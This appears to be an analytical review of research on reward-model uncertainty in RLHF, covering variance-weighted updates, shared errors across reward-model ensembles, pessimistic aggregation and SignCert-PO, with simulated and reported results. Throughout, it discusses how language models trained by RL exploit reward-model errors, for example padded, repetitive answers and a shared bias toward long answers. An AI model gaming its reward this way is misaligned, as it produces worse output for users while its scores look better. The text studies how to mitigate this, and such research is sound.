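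In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same roughly 50,000 preference pairs, with identical settings, to measure how much their scores differ. Across four sets of benchmark prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from about 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. The difference in score between a preferred response and a rejected one also varied across models, so different zero points do not fully explain the variance.

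The ten models were less independent than this suggests, because they were ten output layers, or heads, on one frozen network, and each training pass updated all of them together. Their disagreement therefore comes mostly from different starting weights, as in Bootstrapped DQN, and cannot reveal errors in the shared network.

Banerjee and colleagues then compared two ways to improve on a reference policy, the language model before this stage. Both maximize estimated reward within a limit on how far the policy can move. Here dᵢ is the change in the probability of response i, and σᵢ² is the variance of its estimated reward.

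- The unweighted policy, a mean-only rule, requires Σ dᵢ² ≤ ε.
- The weighted policy, a variance-aware rule, requires Σ σᵢ²dᵢ² ≤ ε′, so it moves less on responses with uncertain rewards.

In a simulation with three responses, the worst one had by far the most uncertain estimate. Over 1,000 draws of the estimates, the unweighted policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than the uniform reference policy, compared with 0.15% for the weighted policy. The 0.15% can't be a direct count, because it would equal 1.5 draws, but the difference is large.

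### The chance of ending up worse

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the weighted policy is never more likely than the unweighted one to do worse than the reference policy. Their proof omits the requirement that probabilities sum to one. The result still holds with that requirement, at least for steps small enough that no probability reaches zero. Such steps are possible when the reference policy is uniform.

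Let the true rewards be r₁, r₂ and r₃, and let Rᵢ be the estimate of rᵢ. The best small steps are

- unweighted: dᵢ = s(Rᵢ − average of the estimates)
- weighted: dᵢ = s(Rᵢ − m)/σᵢ²,

where m is the average of the estimates weighted by 1/σᵢ². The positive number s makes the step as long as the limit allows. The true improvement is Σ dᵢrᵢ. Since s multiplies the whole sum, it affects the size of the improvement but not its sign, so the step size drops out of the chance of getting worse.

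Take true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and estimate variances of 9, 1 and 1. For the unweighted policy, the improvement has the same sign as

R₃ − R₁,

which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 9 = 10. The chance that it is negative is Φ(−2/√10), or about 26%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For the weighted policy, the improvement has the same sign as

11R₃ − 8R₂ − 3R₁.

Its mean is 22 − 8 = 14 and its variance is 121 + 64 + 81 = 266, so the chance is Φ(−14/√266), or about 20%. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no other combination whose coefficients sum to zero has a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation, so weighting never raises the risk under these assumptions. With equal variances, the two steps point in the same direction and the risks are equal.

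The weighted policy is safer, but it can gain less. Banerjee and colleagues set ε′ to ε times the smallest variance, which is 1 here. With that choice, if the estimates were exactly right, the unweighted policy would gain 1.41√ε and the weighted policy 0.86√ε.

### Eighty policies per method

Banerjee and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train 80 policies with each method for each of seven combinations of language model and reward source. For GPT-2, the training reward was the average of the ten heads, and a separate, larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. For the other six combinations, a commercial or open language model gave a range for how readers would rate a text's style on a scale from 1 to 100. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint.

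The table lists the unweighted result first, then the weighted one. The variance is across policies, and the last column is the estimated chance of doing worse than the reference.

| Policy and reward source | Mean true reward | Variance | Chance of doing worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten heads | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.076, 0.012 | 29%, 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21, 29.25 | 0.13, 0.04 | 48%, 41% |
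| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09, 33.06 | 0.18, 0.02 | 36%, 7% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97, 45.98 | 0.06, 0.02 | 18%, 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37, 28.36 | 0.05, 0.02 | 29%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12, 32.13 | 0.09, 0.02 | 39%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01, 46.00 | 0.05, 0.02 | 29%, 24% |

Weighting reduced the spread every time and did not significantly change the mean. It is less certain that weighting lowered the risk. Banerjee and colleagues report significant reductions in all seven cases, but for the three smallest, a standard test with 80 policies per method gives p-values of about 0.19 to 0.24, above the 0.05 threshold. The gains over the reference were also tiny. If the results are roughly normal, the figures imply they were at most about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale in the six tests with rating ranges.

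Those six tests satisfy the theorem's main assumptions by design, because the noise is random, centered on the truth and of known variance. Only the GPT-2 test allows the reward model to be systematically wrong, and it gave one of the largest reductions in risk.

Even there, the cause is not fully clear. The weighted version multiplies the penalty for leaving the reference policy by σ², which averaged more than 4 on the benchmark responses, so its overall penalty was also much stronger. In the small-step theory, a stronger penalty would shrink both the average gain and the spread, but the average gain did not shrink. That suggests the weighting itself helped, though comparing it with a uniform penalty of the same average strength would have been a better test.

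When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the uncertainty became more even across responses. The ratio of the two methods' variances then fell from 4.5 to 1.8, as the theory predicts.

### Errors that every reward model shares

The theorem assumes that the learner knows the variances and that errors are Gaussian, independent across responses and centered on zero. For the example with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the next table gives the chance of doing worse than the reference when one assumption is changed at a time.

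| Change | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 20% |
| Errors on responses 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 | 26% | 24% |
| Learner assigns the variance of 9 to response 3 instead of response 1 | 26% | 34% |
| Every reward model overrates all responses by 3 | 26% | 20% |
| Every reward model overrates response 1 by 3 | 62% | 38% |
| Every reward model overrates response 2 by 3 | 26% | 73% |

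An error that is the same for all responses cancels out. The last row shows the dangerous case, where the reward models give response 2 similar scores, so the weighted policy gives its estimate a large weight, but the scores are all wrong in the same way. Variance weighting then makes the policy much more likely to get worse.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't expose such errors. Suppose each of J reward models has an error c + u, where c is common to all of them and u is its own. The variance of the average's error is

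Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J, which does not contain c. With ten models, Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4, the disagreement is 3.6 but the average has an error variance of only 0.4. With Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 0.1, the disagreement is 0.09 and the error variance is 4.01. A penalty on disagreement would punish the reliable average and spare the unreliable one.

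If every reward model overrates long answers, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were better. More models or better statistics therefore cannot reveal the error. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as answers that someone has checked.

Optimization makes shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate when a system draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Apart from any constant offset, the bound is √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the average, or a somewhat larger number if the errors are not Gaussian. For K = 32, the bound is 2.6 standard deviations. In one of their audits, an average of four reward models was only as accurate as an average of about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned model, whose own noise looks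 like an error that all four share.

### Uncertainty penalties against over-optimization

Before 2026, researchers had proposed several ways to combine an ensemble's scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. An imagined adversary shifts the distribution of possible rewards r downward but pays a cost for changing it. The resulting score is

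−β ln E[e^(−r/β)],

where β sets the cost. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. If the distribution is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the score is exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 5 and two give it 0. With β = 10, the exact formula and the Gaussian version both give 3.78. With β = 0.5, the exact formula gives 0.80, but the Gaussian version gives −0.44, which is lower than any model's score. The Gaussian version also depends on an estimate of the variance, which has a relative error of about 71% when it is computed from only five scores.

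Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and they stress that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. They also derive an optimistic counterpart, μ + σ²/(2β), from a Bayesian argument. The designer's choice of pessimism or optimism, rather than the data, therefore determines the sign of the variance term.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single reward model that predicts a range for each score. Training compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their illustration, a padded, repetitive response gets an inflated score of 20 and raises the average to 9, so training discourages a good response that scored 8. They give less weight to responses with wide ranges and report less reward hacking on three preference datasets.

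Some methods calibrate the ranges of predicted reward on held-out data so that a chosen share of them contain the true reward. This guarantee depends on new responses resembling the calibration data, which becomes less likely as training changes the language model. A wide range may also reflect noise from disagreement among the people who rated similar responses, rather than a lack of knowledge about the reward.

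*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without an ensemble penalty. The penalty was a multiple of the variance across three reward models. The table shows how often a stronger model, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained model's output to a human-written one. TL;DR is a summarization task, and AlpacaFarm tests instruction following.

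| Task and model | Before training | No penalty | Ensemble penalty | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

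The ensemble penalty did worse than no penalty in all four summarization tests. It did better in both AlpacaFarm tests, where training without a penalty made the models worse, but it left them only about as good as they were before training. Four of the six penalty results come from a single run. The ensemble also used smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, although larger ones did not help the 1B model on TL;DR.

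Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, uses one reward model. For each response, it calculates Δ, the size of the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response's score to the other side of the group's average. The response gets a weight of 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a tolerance. Responses with a small Δ therefore get little weight, or negative weight if Δ is below ε. The method beat the ensemble penalty in all six tests, but it did not prevent over-optimization when the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy was very small.

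Afrin and Shihab tested aggregation rules on a simpler task, choosing the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, where they could check correctness. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the plain mean of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems, adding an uncertainty penalty gave 13, and using the best single reward model gave 9. The difference of one problem is far too small to show that the penalty improves on the plain mean. The language model that wrote the answers was also weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct.
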